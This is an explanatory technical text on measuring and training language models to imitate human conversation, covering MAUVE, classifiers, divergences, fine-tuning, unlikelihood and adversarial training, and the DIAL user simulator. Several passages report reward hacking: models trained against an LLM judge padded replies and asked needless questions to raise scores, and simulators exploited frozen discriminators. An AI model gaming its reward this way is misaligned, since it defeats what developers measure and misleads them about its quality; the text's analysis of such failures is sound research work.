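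The follow-up paper by Pillutla and colleagues disputes the conclusion about clusters. Other ways of comparing the embeddings worked nearly as well, while methods that used raw strings did badly, so Pillutla and colleagues credit the embeddings for the measure's success. Even scores based on GloVe, an old method that gives each word a fixed embedding, matched human ratings about as well as scores based on GPT-2. But averaging GloVe embeddings ignores word order, so scrambled sentences would get the same score as the originals. Agreement with raters on eight systems is therefore a weak test of what a measure can detect.

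He and colleagues tested this more directly by damaging human paragraphs of about 256 tokens. They replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones and recomputed MAUVE:

| Position of the random tokens | GPT-2 embeddings | RoBERTa embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

By default, MAUVE embeds text with GPT-2 and takes the embedding at the final token. GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby text, and the final token of a chat belongs to the reply, so the default score may barely change when replies don't fit what someone said several turns earlier.

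### The accuracy of a fresh classifier

A developer can also train a classifier to tell human exchanges from the model's and test it on exchanges it hasn't seen. With equal numbers of each, random guessing is right 50% of the time. The best possible classifier attributes each reply to whichever source produces it more often, and its accuracy is ½ + ½ TV, where TV is the total variation. This accuracy is 74% for the evasive model and 84% for the helpful one.

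A real classifier usually does worse than the best possible one, so a test accuracy of 74% means that total variation is at least 0.48, apart from sampling error. An accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret, since the model may be very humanlike or the classifier may be poor.

The classifier can also estimate the other divergences. If it gives a probability η that a person wrote a reply, then P/Q for that reply is about η/(1 − η), again with equal numbers of human and model replies. The developer can put this ratio into the formula for any f-divergence. Pillutla and colleagues warn in their follow-up that the ratios become unreliable when the two sources are easy to separate. Image researchers have had this problem with neural networks that used small artefacts to distinguish generated pictures from real ones perfectly.

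The same problem probably arises with chat assistants. If an assistant puts bullet points in every answer, a classifier could reach nearly 100% accuracy from the formatting alone. Its accuracy would then stay the same whether the next version of the assistant was more or less natural in other respects.

Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE's rankings correlated with classifier accuracy at 0.96 on generated news and 0.89 on generated stories. MAUVE took much less computation, because the classifier had to be trained separately for each combination of model and sampling method.

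### When raters prefer the less humanlike text

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) gives an example in which MAUVE and human raters disagree. GPT2-XL continued passages from news, Wikipedia and books using two methods of choosing tokens, contrastive search and DoubleExp. DoubleExp had the higher MAUVE score on all three sources, and scored 87.2 out of 100 overall against 82.8 for contrastive search. Raters preferred contrastive search, by 66% to 34% for coherence and 59% to 41% for fluency.

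In earlier work, Pillutla and colleagues offered an explanation for a similar result. Contrastive search picks each token by a fixed rule from fewer than ten candidates, so it can miss the occasional surprising words that people use. That counts as a large error under MAUVE, but a rater who reads one passage at a time can't notice which words never appear. In addition, the raters were judging coherence and fluency, not whether a person wrote the text.

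So DoubleExp's output may well have been closer to human writing, as its MAUVE score indicated. In the 2021 tests, the better-rated systems were mostly larger models whose output was also closer to human text, so quality and similarity to human text rarely conflicted. Rodemann and colleagues use the disagreement to argue against aligning AI with observed human behaviour in general. Two decoding methods on one old model are too little evidence for that claim, but they do show that a developer shouldn't use MAUVE in place of quality ratings.

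### Using the measures in practice

None of these measures checks whether a reply is true, so copying a common human error can improve a model's score.

Contradictions between turns are also easy to miss when replies are compared one at a time. The subtitle chatbot gave two contradictory answers about its job, though each answer alone could have come from a person. To catch this, a developer has to let the model hold whole conversations, compare them with human ones, and have people read some of the model's.

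Detecting rare replies takes a large sample. A reply that people give once in 10,000 times is more likely than not to be absent from a sample of 5,000. Perplexity also barely changes when a model almost never gives such a reply, because making it a thousand times too rare adds only 0.0007 nats to the forward KL.

Small samples also make MAUVE scores too high, so Pillutla and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 human texts and 1,000 model texts. One likely cause is that the newer version of MAUVE adds half a text to the count for each of the 500 clusters to avoid zeros. With 100 texts in each set, the added 250 make up 71% of both totals, so the two sets look alike whatever the model wrote. With 5,000 texts in each, they make up 5%.

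They also recommend texts of at least 256 tokens, which most chat messages don't reach, and advise against reading much into a single score. A developer should use the same sample size, embedding model and settings for every system in a comparison, and repeat the calculation to see how much the score varies. It also helps to score one set of human replies against another. In He and colleagues' experiment, undamaged human text scored 0.961 rather than 1, so a model that scored 0.96 there would have had no room to improve.

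*SynthTextEval* (Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues, 2025) combines a Fréchet distance, MAUVE and perplexity in one toolkit, partly because each is known to miss some errors. Using more than one measure matters most when one of them has guided training, since that training doesn't push the model to remove errors the measure can't detect. For example, a developer who selected models by MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings could choose one that opens every long message with ten random tokens, because they would lower the score by only about 1%. A newly trained classifier would detect them immediately.

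## Training by predicting what people said

Supervised fine-tuning on dialogue needs only a log of conversations and the loss that language models already train on. The developer splits each conversation at every turn. The messages so far become the context x, and the next human message becomes the target y. A chat of four messages gives three examples, because the first message has nothing before it. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) turned the 11,118 training dialogues of DailyDialog into 76,052 examples this way.

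Training then minimises the fine-tuning loss, −ln Q(y | x), averaged over the examples. If 60 people out of 100 answer an apology with "no worries" and 40 with "all good", training on either reply raises its probability and lowers the other's. The average loss is lowest when Q gives the two replies probabilities of 60% and 40%.

A user simulator learns to predict only the user's messages. For each conversation, Naous and colleagues also add one example whose correct output is the marker that ends the conversation. Their 343,951 training conversations gave 1,047,930 examples, and training UserLM-8b on them took 227 hours on four GPUs.

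The trained model also resembled real users in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. Its opening messages were as varied in vocabulary as people's, scoring 94.6 on a measure of diversity, compared with 94.0 for real users and 74.4 for a prompted GPT-4o. An AI-text detector gave them an average 80% chance of being human, compared with 90% for real messages and at most 3% for those of prompted assistants. Naous and colleagues got worse results when they started from an assistant of the same size instead of a base model. Perplexity on PRISM was then 27.25, while the version trained from the base model never exceeded 14.92.

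Developers usually clean the log first, which changes P. Suh and colleagues started with 837,989 WildChat conversations and kept 301,396 after removing duplicates, conversations in languages other than English, and formulaic requests that users often paste in. A simulator trained on the remainder will rarely produce such requests, although real WildChat users often sent them.

Current projects use much more data. *MIMESIS* (2026) first trains its simulator to predict the next human message on 21.2 million examples, about twenty times as many as UserLM-8b had, from 62 collections.

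### Human histories in training, its own in use

During fine-tuning, a person wrote all of the user's earlier messages in the context, but when the simulator is running, it has written them itself. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. One odd message puts the simulator in a situation its training examples don't cover, which makes another odd message more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) explains that exposure bias also occurs within a single reply, where small errors in early tokens carry over to later ones.

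*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) applies a 2011 result on imitation learning to dialogue. Errors can grow with the square of the conversation's length, but they grow only in proportion to the length if an expert corrects the model in the situations its own replies lead to. Suppose a simulator has a 1% chance of going off script at each turn and never recovers. On average, it spends 0.53 turns off script in a ten-turn conversation and 1.97 in a twenty-turn one, so doubling the length almost quadruples the errors. This example is pessimistic, because the simulator may recover if the assistant asks what the user meant.

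Developers compute perplexity on human histories, so it can't reveal the problem. The assistant's replies can also differ from those in the training data. Suh and colleagues' WildChat logs contain replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a simulator trained on them receives replies unlike those in its training data whenever it talks to a newer assistant.

There is some evidence of drift in practice. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tracks which parts of a task the user reveals at each turn. Turns that contribute nothing to the task make up 6.9% of real users' turns but 18.6% to 50.5% for most of the fine-tuned simulators. Exposure bias would produce this pattern, but so would a simulator that had never learned to follow its goal closely. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports this second weakness in fine-tuned simulators,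 which write realistic messages but are hard to steer towards a particular intent.

One remedy is to train the simulator on its own conversation histories. *TRACER* (2026) starts with supervised fine-tuning, then has the simulator hold whole conversations with a fixed assistant. Reinforcement learning rewards the simulator when the course of a conversation stays close to that of a matching human one. The comparison uses dynamic time warping, which aligns sequences that move at different speeds, so the simulator isn't penalised for reaching the same point a turn later.

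### Unlikelihood training

Older dialogue models failed more visibly, by overusing common words and repeating themselves. Li, Roller and colleagues measured this in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), using ConvAI2, a set of chats in which each speaker has a short personality description. The frequent words that make up 40% of the human text made up 49.1% of their fine-tuned model's output. In long answers to questions, 61.7% of the model's word sequences duplicated others in the same answer, compared with 1.0% for people.

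Their remedy adds a second loss that lowers the probability of selected tokens. To correct word frequencies, the model writes a reply of its own, with tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, and training minimises

[fine-tuning loss] − α Σ β(c_t) ln(1 − Q(c_t | x, c₁, …, c_t₋₁)).

The number α sets the strength of the correction. The term −ln(1 − Q) is about 0.01 when the model gives the token a probability of 1% and 2.3 when it gives 90%, so the penalty for an overused token grows with the model's confidence in it. The weight β(c) is m ln(m/h), where m is the token's share of the model's recent output and h is its share of human text. If "i" makes up 6% of the model's tokens and 4% of the tokens in human text, its weight is 0.06 × ln 1.5, or 0.024. Tokens that the model underuses get no penalty. Without that exception, the weights would add up to the reverse KL between the two lists of word frequencies.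 The method therefore adds a rough form of reverse KL to a loss that lowers forward KL, but it compares single words and ignores context.

With α at 1,000, the common words' share fell to 39.9%, almost exactly the human figure. But perplexity on human replies rose from 11.4 to 14.4, and the rarest words, which make up 10% of human text, made up only 7.3% of the model's. Li and colleagues also asked annotators to compare pairs of conversations and choose the partner they would rather talk to for a long time. The annotators significantly preferred the models with α at 10 and 100 to the ordinary fine-tuned one. They did not significantly prefer the model with α at 1,000, which came closest to the human share of common words.

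Most of the overuse came from the way the model generated text. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model always took the most probable token. When they sampled from Q instead, the same model used common words 39.4% of the time and the rarest words 10.1%, with no extra training. They objected that sampled replies shared fewer words with the recorded reply, scoring 0.141 on a word-overlap measure compared with 0.199. This objection isn't strong, because the measure penalizes any reply that differs from one person's recorded answer, even if many other people would have given that reply.

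The same loss can also reduce contradictions. For this use, the tokens to suppress came from sentence pairs that people had helped to label as consistent or contradictory, rather than from comparing word frequencies. After a speaker says they don't like running, the ordinary model gave "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, which means it rated the contradiction as slightly more likely. Unlikelihood training changed these to 226.9 and 9.4. Across the test pairs, the ordinary model rated an unrelated but consistent sentence as more likely than a contradictory one 18% of the time, compared with 78% after unlikelihood training.

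Li and colleagues attribute the original failure partly to shared words, since a contradiction often repeats most of the sentence it contradicts. People seldom contradict themselves so directly, so a model that matched P wouldn't either. The labels corrected an error that this small network hadn't learned to avoid from ordinary conversations. The method dates from a time of small models and greedy decoding, and UserLM-8b's varied opening messages show that plain fine-tuning can now produce vocabulary as varied as people's.

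### Reasoning as a hidden variable

More recently, Gandhi and colleagues tested whether a model predicts people better if it can reason first. They trained copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, on DailyDialog. The training signal was either the log-probability of the true reply or a score from an LLM judge, and they tried each with and without reasoning. Training on log-probability without reasoning is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

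With reasoning, the model writes a passage of thought z and then a reply. The log contains the reply but not what the speaker was thinking, so z is a hidden variable, and the probability of the reply is an average over every thought the model might have:

Q(y | x) = Σ Q(z | x) Q(y | x, z).

Nobody can add up all possible thoughts. Gandhi and colleagues therefore use Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

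ln Q(y | x) ≥ L = Σ Q(z | x) ln Q(y | x, z).

The right-hand side, L, is easy to estimate by sampling a few thoughts and averaging the log probability of the true reply after each. Suppose the model has two equally likely thoughts, and the true reply has a probability of 0.4 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The reply's overall probability is 0.25, and the logarithm of that is −1.39. L is the average of ln 0.4 and ln 0.1, which is −1.61. Raising L raises a guaranteed minimum for the log of the overall probability, which is the quantity the developer cares about.

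The model's parameters affect both Q(z | x) and Q(y | x, z), so the product rule gives the gradient two parts. The identity ∇Q(z | x) = Q(z | x) ∇ln Q(z | x) turns the first factor's part into an average over sampled thoughts. Writing E for that average,

∇L = E[∇ln Q(y | x, z)] + E[(ln Q(y | x, z) − b) ∇ln Q(z | x)].

The first term is supervised fine-tuning with the thought added to the context, which teaches the model to predict the human reply given its own thought. The second term is reinforcement learning on the thoughts, with the log-probability of the true reply after each thought as its reward. The baseline b reduces noise in the updates without changing their average direction. With b at −1.61, the first thought in the example scores +0.69 and the second −0.69, so training makes the first more likely. In practice, Gandhi and colleagues sample 16 thoughts for each context and score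 each one relative to the group.

Wang and colleagues use a version of this method as a baseline for their own. It divides the reward by the reply's length and leaves out the supervised part, so it doesn't test the full objective.

The bound also affects what kind of thought the model learns. In the "no worries" and "all good" example, a model could choose "no worries" in its thoughts 60% of the time and "all good" 40% of the time, then write its choice with 99% probability. Averaged over its thoughts, its replies match people's almost exactly, and the average log-probability of a human reply is −0.67. But the model chooses before it sees the human reply, so the two disagree 48% of the time, and in each of those cases the human reply has a log-probability of ln 0.01. L is therefore −2.22. A model that still gives the two replies 60% and 40% after every thought reaches −0.67. The objective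 therefore favors thoughts that interpret the situation over thoughts that settle on a particular reply.

Models can also learn the reasoning from people's reports of their own thinking. *MIMESIS* follows its first stage with fine-tuning on 2,155 conversations from *ThoughtTrace* (2026), in which users reported their motivations and how they interpreted the assistant's responses. The model learns to write a reasoning trace based on these reports, followed by the message the user sent. This avoids the bound, but self-reports are scarce and people don't always know why they said something.

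### Predicting replies compared with pleasing a judge

In the other two conditions, the judge compared each generated reply with the real one. It gave up to one point for similarity of meaning and up to one for including all the information in the real reply. The total was the reward for reinforcement learning. The win rate in the table is how often annotators chose the model's reply over the real one.

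| Model | Mean log-probability of true replies | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Hidden reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge, without reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The log-probabilities are presumably averages per token, because the total for a whole reply would be far lower. If so, fine-tuning cut perplexity from about 35 to 5.6, and hidden reasoning cut it to 3.5.

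The judge's scores rose throughout training, reaching about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it, while the models got worse at predicting what people said. This is a clear case of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its measured reward without achieving what the reward is meant to measure. The models wrote very long replies, restated details of the conversation, asked needless questions and put several alternative replies in brackets. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the models found others.

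The scoring rule is partly to blame. A model that can't see the true reply can include more of its information by covering many possibilities, so rewarding completeness favours long replies even when the judge applies the rule correctly. The judge was also weak. It was another copy of the 3-billion-parameter model under training, and Gandhi and colleagues report that the same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which they didn't use because of its cost. They chose the two criteria because Claude's scores on them correlated with human annotations at above 0.5 on 50 samples, compared with about 0.35 for style and intention. They accepted the small judge because it agreed with Claude. The experiment is strong evidence against rewarding similarity as scored by a small judge, but it doesn't test a judge that guesses which of two replies a person wrote, the kind Wang and colleagues use.

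The −10.2 may exaggerate how much reasoning hurt. If the judge-trained model chose a reply while reasoning, it would then give any other reply a very low probability, even if its own reply was natural. But this model also won no comparisons, so it clearly didn't write like a person.

The evidence that hidden reasoning beats ordinary fine-tuning is weaker. Two annotators each judged 100 replies per model, so the win rates of 47.25% and 49.75% differ by only five judgements out of 200, well within chance. The gap in log-probability is larger, but the training curve for hidden reasoning starts at about −2.4 instead of −3.56. The prompt may explain part of that higher starting point, since Gandhi and colleagues say that refining it had a substantial effect. They also limited extreme rewards, which would raise the curve if it shows the limited values.

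One of their examples shows what reasoning might add. In it, a mother is talking to a child with a rash. The fine-tuned model replied "Maybe you should go to the doctor", as if the child could go alone. The reasoning model offered to call the doctor and stay at home.

A win rate near 50% also doesn't mean that the model's replies were indistinguishable from human ones. Annotators chose the more natural and appropriate reply or declared a tie, so a model with little variety might still do well. The result may not extend beyond DailyDialog's polite practice dialogues.

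### Base models as mixtures of people

A base model has already been trained to predict the next token in a huge amount of mostly human text. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that this makes it a good simulator without further training. They train no new model. They use "persona mixture model" to mean a model that behaves like a weighted mixture of many possible speakers, each with their own goals, mood and beliefs. The conversation so far narrows the mixture, so a few messages from one person make the model's next message more like that person's.

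They compared seven base models with the assistants built from them, on five sets of conversations. The base models received a plain transcript ending with the speaker's label, and the assistants received an instruction to continue as the user. The table gives MAUVE scores for the three largest pairs, which have 14 to 24 billion parameters.

| Conversations | Base models | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
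| Reddit threads | 0.96–0.97 | 0.77–0.90 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.50–0.87 |
| LMSYS-Chat, another chatbot log | 0.95 | 0.60–0.83 |
| MultiWOZ, booking and travel enquiries | 0.67–0.71 | 0.51–0.75 |
| DialOp, planning an itinerary | 0.56–0.64 | 0.08–0.49 |

Base models come very close to human text on the first three sets, but are much further from it when the user has a fixed task. On MultiWOZ, one assistant scored higher than any base model. Kang and colleagues embedded the replies without their contexts, so even the high scores don't measure whether each reply fitted its conversation.

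The models matched people less closely on perplexity, which is higher for text a model predicts less well. If a model matched people exactly, its own messages would be as predictable to it as theirs. Kang and colleagues describe the base models as near this parity, but on Reddit the largest one had a perplexity of 10.7 on human comments and 17.2 on its own, so its comments were noticeably more erratic than people's. The assistants had a much larger gap in the opposite direction. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 32.2 on human comments and 2.8 on its own, so it predicted its own text easily and human text poorly.

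In one example from DialOp, the user has a private list of wishes, and the other person opens by asking how they are. The human and the base model both replied that they were fine and said thanks. The assistant replied that it was good and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across the tests, assistants expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

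To keep a base model on topic, Kang and colleagues pair it with an assistant that picks the best of several candidate messages but can't rewrite them. On MultiWOZ, this *tandem* setup raised one base model's MAUVE score from 0.67 to 0.87 and lowered another's from 0.71 to 0.40, so the benefit isn't reliable. In their results, base models alone are more diverse than tandems, although they say tandems are the best overall for both accuracy and diversity.

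These results leave it unclear how much fine-tuning adds. Naous and colleagues measured a perplexity of 98.29 for Llama3-8b-Base on WildChat users' messages without a stated goal, and 5.60 for UserLM-8b, which they trained from it. Kang and colleagues measured 4.33 for Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the same base model, without fine-tuning. The test messages differ, since Kang and colleagues left out opening messages, which are harder to predict because nothing comes before them. The plain transcript may also have suited the base model better than the format Naous and colleagues used. Kang and colleagues didn't test UserLM-8b, so nobody has compared the two approaches on the same messages. A developer could cheaply test a base model with a plain transcript before paying for fine-tuning.

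## Training against a discriminator

Fine-tuning never scores anything the model writes. In adversarial training, the model writes the replies and a discriminator supplies the reward. The developer repeats these steps:

1. Take contexts from a log of human conversations and have the model reply to each one.
2. Train the discriminator on equal numbers of human and model replies, each with its context, to estimate the probability that a person wrote the reply.
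3. Have the model write new replies and turn the discriminator's estimate for each into a reward.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make high-reward replies more likely.
5. Go back to step 1 with the changed model.

Developers can run the same loop with a stronger model's replies in place of human ones, which moves Q towards that model.

The model can also write whole conversations for the discriminator to score. This helps with exposure bias, because if the model's third message departs from how people talk, the resulting conversation is unlike the human ones and gets a low reward. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, found a similar benefit in simulated robot control, where adversarial methods beat plain imitation mainly because they matched the situations the expert got into as well as the expert's action in each one.

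### From the discriminator to reverse KL

For a given context, let η(y) be the discriminator's probability that a person wrote reply y. With equal numbers of human and model replies, the usual classification loss is, up to a constant factor,

−Σ [P(y) ln η(y) + Q(y) ln(1 − η(y))].

Setting the slope to zero for each reply gives P(y)/η(y) = Q(y)/(1 − η(y)), so the best possible discriminator has

η(y) = P(y) / (P(y) + Q(y)).

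This is the share of the copies of y in the training data that came from people. The odds η/(1 − η) then equal P/Q, and the log-odds equal ln[P(y)/Q(y)]. If the log-odds are the reward, the model's average reward is

Σ Q(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)] = −KL(Q‖P).

Raising the average reward therefore lowers the reverse KL, and the developer never needs to know P(y).

In the apology example, suppose the model says "no worries" 90% of the time and "all good" 10%, while people say "no worries" 60% of the time and "all good" 40%. The best discriminator gives "no worries" an η of 0.4, for a reward of −0.41, and "all good" an η of 0.8, for a reward of +1.39. The average reward over the model's replies is −0.23, which is the negative of the reverse KL.

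Other ways of turning η into a reward lower other divergences. Go and colleagues' rule, which gives each f-divergence its own reward, also works in the opposite direction:

| Reward for a reply | Divergence it lowers |
|---|---|
| ln[η/(1 − η)] | Reverse KL |
| −ln(1 − η) | Jensen–Shannon |
| η | KL(P‖M), where M is the average of P and Q |
| 1 if η is above ½, otherwise 0 | Total variation |

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the results for reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, and the results for the other two divergences follow from the same rule.

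### Why the discriminator has to keep up

These results hold only for the Q that produced the discriminator's training data. In the example, "all good" earns the higher reward because the model underuses it. A frozen discriminator still gives "all good" a reward of 1.39 after the model reaches the human rate of 40%, so reinforcement learning keeps raising its probability until the model gives no other reply. The reverse KL is then 0.92, four times its starting value. A discriminator retrained once the model matched the human rates of 60% and 40% would give both replies an η of ½ and a reward of zero, so training would favour neither. Ghasemipour and colleagues say that their procedure converges to the expert's behaviour if it finds the best discriminator at every iteration.

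The discriminator also has to be accurate, but it can only learn about replies like those in its samples. It may give a high η to a string that neither people nor the model has written yet, and reinforcement learning tends to find such strings. Using a prompted general language model as the judge doesn't avoid this problem, and the judge's scores may not equal P/(P + Q) even for ordinary replies.

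*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* tests discriminator retraining on UserLM-2.0, an eight-billion-parameter user simulator. The simulator is rewarded for covering the user's task and ending the conversation at the right point. It also gets a reward of 1 whenever a much smaller discriminator gives its messages an η above ½, which is the total-variation reward in the table. With a frozen discriminator, the simulator reached the maximum of this reward within 75 training steps by writing fewer, much longer messages. For the released version, the researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps, taking half its examples from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones.

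Three detectors then scored the finished simulators' conversations, and a conversation counted as natural if any one of them gave it at least 50%. By this lenient standard, 71.8% of UserLM-2.0's conversations passed, compared with 68.2% before reinforcement learning. When the discriminator was frozen, only 11.3% passed, which was worse than the 42.0% from training on the other rewards with no discriminator.

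The strictest of the three detectors is a new discriminator trained on the finished simulator's own conversations. It gave UserLM-2.0 an average probability of 9.4% of being human, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning, while real conversations scored 96.4%. By this measure, reinforcement learning made the simulator easier to recognise. The task rewards may be partly responsible, because training without any naturalness reward gave 6.6%. But removing the coverage and termination rewards lowered the score to 2.7%, perhaps because that version seldom ended its conversations. Retraining the discriminator seems to have limited the decline from reinforcement learning without making the simulator more humanlike on this test.

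### The first dialogue version

Li and colleagues applied adversarial training to chatbots in 2017, after it had worked well for images. An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's error because a slight change to a pixel changes the score slightly. Words can't be changed slightly, so the researchers used a *policy gradient*, the kind of update that Gandhi and colleagues later applied to hidden thoughts. The reward is η, and a reply becomes more likely if it scores higher than predicted for its context and less likely if it scores lower.

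This update treats every token in a reply alike. In the paper's example, someone asks "what's your name", a person answers "I am John", and the model answers "I don't know". The low score makes all three of the model's words less likely, although "I" was a good start. To reward each partial reply separately, the researchers tried having the model finish each one five times and averaging the discriminator's scores, which takes 100 complete replies to score one reply of 20 tokens. They also tried training the discriminator on partial replies. That was much faster but made the discriminator less accurate, so they preferred the slower method when time allowed.

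Training was still unstable. After a few hours, the model's perplexity on human replies rose sharply, even though the model had started from ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues explain that if the model happens to get worse, the discriminator easily recognises its replies and gives them all low scores. These scores push the model away from bad replies without giving it an example of a good one, and it is very unlikely to generate one by chance. They therefore followed each adversarial update with an ordinary fine-tuning update on a human reply, so training alternates between maximising the discriminator's reward and minimising forward KL.

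A separately trained evaluator then classified replies as human or machine-generated, a task on which random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. It was wrong 9.8% of the time on the adversarial model's replies, and 4.9% on the ordinary model's when that model always chose the most probable token. When the researchers sampled from the ordinary model instead, the evaluator's error rate rose to 37.2%. The researchers argue that sampling only seemed better, because many of the sampled replies were incoherent or irrelevant. A classifier distinguished the sampled replies from randomly chosen human lines with only 68% accuracy, compared with 95% for the adversarial model's replies.

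If that is right, the evaluator was too weak to detect irrelevant replies. Its accuracy had also been off by an average of 19 percentage points in tests where the correct accuracy was known, such as distinguishing human replies from other human replies (50%) or from random lines (100%).

Human ratings are better evidence for the method. Judges compared the adversarial model with an earlier system designed to avoid generic replies. They preferred the adversarial model's reply 62% of the time and the earlier system's 18%, and the rest were ties. For three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. But the judges chose the better output rather than the more human one, so their ratings don't measure how close either model was to P.

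### A reward based on words and question marks

In *Limitation Learning*, Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025) examined what a discriminator had learned to reward. They used *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), a version of the loop that comes from robotics, with the reward −ln(1 − η). They trained a small recurrent network on film dialogue, with one line as context and replies of at most five tokens.

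The replies with the highest and lowest rewards both tended to occur where the film character had answered with a question. The model earned high rewards for combining words with question marks and low rewards for question marks alone. One of its highest-scoring replies was "ok what ? she good ?", in response to "i was just wondering", where the film character had asked "wondering what ?". One of its lowest-scoring replies was three question marks, in response to "turn around!", where the character had said "what ?". The question mark was the second most common token in the data, after the full stop. The discriminator had apparently learned that a human reply contains words and often a question mark, but not that the words have to make sense together.

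The researchers also gave the discriminator random strings of five tokens. Most got low rewards, but a few scored highly even though they were nonsense. The evidence is mainly a handful of examples from a tiny model, and a large pretrained discriminator would probably reject these particular replies. UserLM-2.0's long messages show that current models can still fail in the same way, though the feature involved is harder to spot in a single reply.

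### DIAL, step by step

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, a paper they revised in 2026, replace policy gradients with preference pairs. They built simulated users for Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, to find its failures before real users encounter them. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 160,000 real sessions. The simulator receives the user's profile, summaries of earlier sessions and a summary of the session it should recreate. Each round of adversarial training then has five steps:

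1. The simulator holds sessions with a fixed set of chatbots.
2. A new discriminator with eight billion parameters learns to tell these sessions from real ones. After each user message, it estimates the probability η that the session is real.
3. Each user message gets a reward equal to the change in log-odds since the previous user message.
4. At the two messages with the lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives. The highest-scoring alternative becomes the preferred half of a pair. The researchers keep a pair only if the preferred reply has a positive reward and the rejected one a negative reward.
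5. The simulator trains on the pairs.

Write L_t for the log-odds after user message t, so the reward for that message is r_t = L_t − L_t₋₁. Over a session of T user messages,

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + … + (L_T − L_T₋₁) = L_T − L₀.

The rewards add up to the log-odds for the whole session, because every intermediate term cancels and L₀, the log-odds before the first message, is zero. L₀ is zero because half the training sessions are real. With a perfect discriminator, the average total reward over simulated sessions is minus the reverse KL between simulated and real sessions.

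For example, if η goes from 50% to 60%, then 30%, then 20%, the log-odds go from 0 to 0.41, −0.85 and −1.39. The three messages score +0.41, −1.25 and −0.54, which add up to −1.39. The second message lowered the log-odds the most, and the simulator would write alternatives to it and to the third. DIAL therefore credits each message separately, much as Li and his co-authors wanted to credit each token.

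A chatbot message also comes between one user message and the next, so if the chatbots behave differently in real and simulated sessions, training rewards or penalizes the user message for that difference. Comparing eight alternative user messages largely avoids this, since they all follow the same chatbot message.

The training method in step 5 is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the loss is −ln[1/(1 + e^−d)], with

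d = β ( ln[Q(y⁺)/Q_ref(y⁺)] − ln[Q(y⁻)/Q_ref(y⁻)] ).

Q_ref is the simulator from the previous round, and Zhu and colleagues set β to 1. At the start of a round Q equals Q_ref, so d is zero and the loss is 0.69. Doubling the probability of the preferred reply and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.22.

A pair records which reply scored higher but not by how much, so DPO only roughly minimizes the reverse KL. The filter in step 4 partly makes up for this. If the simulator matched people exactly, a perfect discriminator would give every message a reward of zero, and no pairs would remain to train on.

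Working in separate rounds with fixed pairs probably limits reward hacking, because the simulator can't keep searching for the discriminator's errors during training. Zhu and colleagues say that this naturally prevents it, but picking the best of eight replies still favours any reply that the discriminator overrates. Each round takes about 2.5 GPU-hours, compared with 55 for the initial fine-tuning.

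### What three rounds changed

| Measure | Fine-tuning only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges' accuracy at spotting the real session | 67% | 64% | 56% | 55% |
| New discriminator's score at turn 10 (0 = guessing, 100 = perfect) | 80.1 | 58.3 | 51.3 | 33.9 |
| MAUVE | 0.944 | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.974 |
| Distinct two-word phrases, as a share of all (real users 0.872) | 0.728 | 0.839 | 0.821 | 0.841 |
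| Correlation between simulated and real chatbot failure rates | 0.528 | 0.685 | 0.818 | 0.781 |
| KL divergence between simulated and real failure types | 0.671 | 0.630 | 0.318 | 0.148 |

Every measure was better after three rounds than after fine-tuning alone. The new discriminator's score is good evidence of real progress because the discriminator was trained on the simulator it is testing. UserLM-2.0 got worse on a similar test, but the two results aren't directly comparable because UserLM-2.0 also had to satisfy task rewards.

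In the human evaluation, the fall from 67% to 55% could fairly easily be chance (p is about 0.08), because four judges each saw only 25 pairs of sessions per simulator, which gives 100 judgements for each. The judges also agreed only weakly on how to rank the four simulators. Their agreement score was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and four people ranking at random would average 0.25.

The judges were members of the team who had used the simulators before. They weren't independent, but knowing the simulators' habits may have made them harder to fool. Six of the paper's eight authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company helped fund the research of a seventh. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiment because the transcripts aren't public, though the code is.

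The correlation with real failure rates matters most to developers because it indicates whether a simulator can rank chatbots before release. This correlation was calculated from only 14 chatbots. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.83 for the fine-tuned simulator and from 0.51 to 0.94 for round two, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.629 with prompting alone, higher than the fine-tuned simulator, though the prompted models exposed far fewer failures than real users do.

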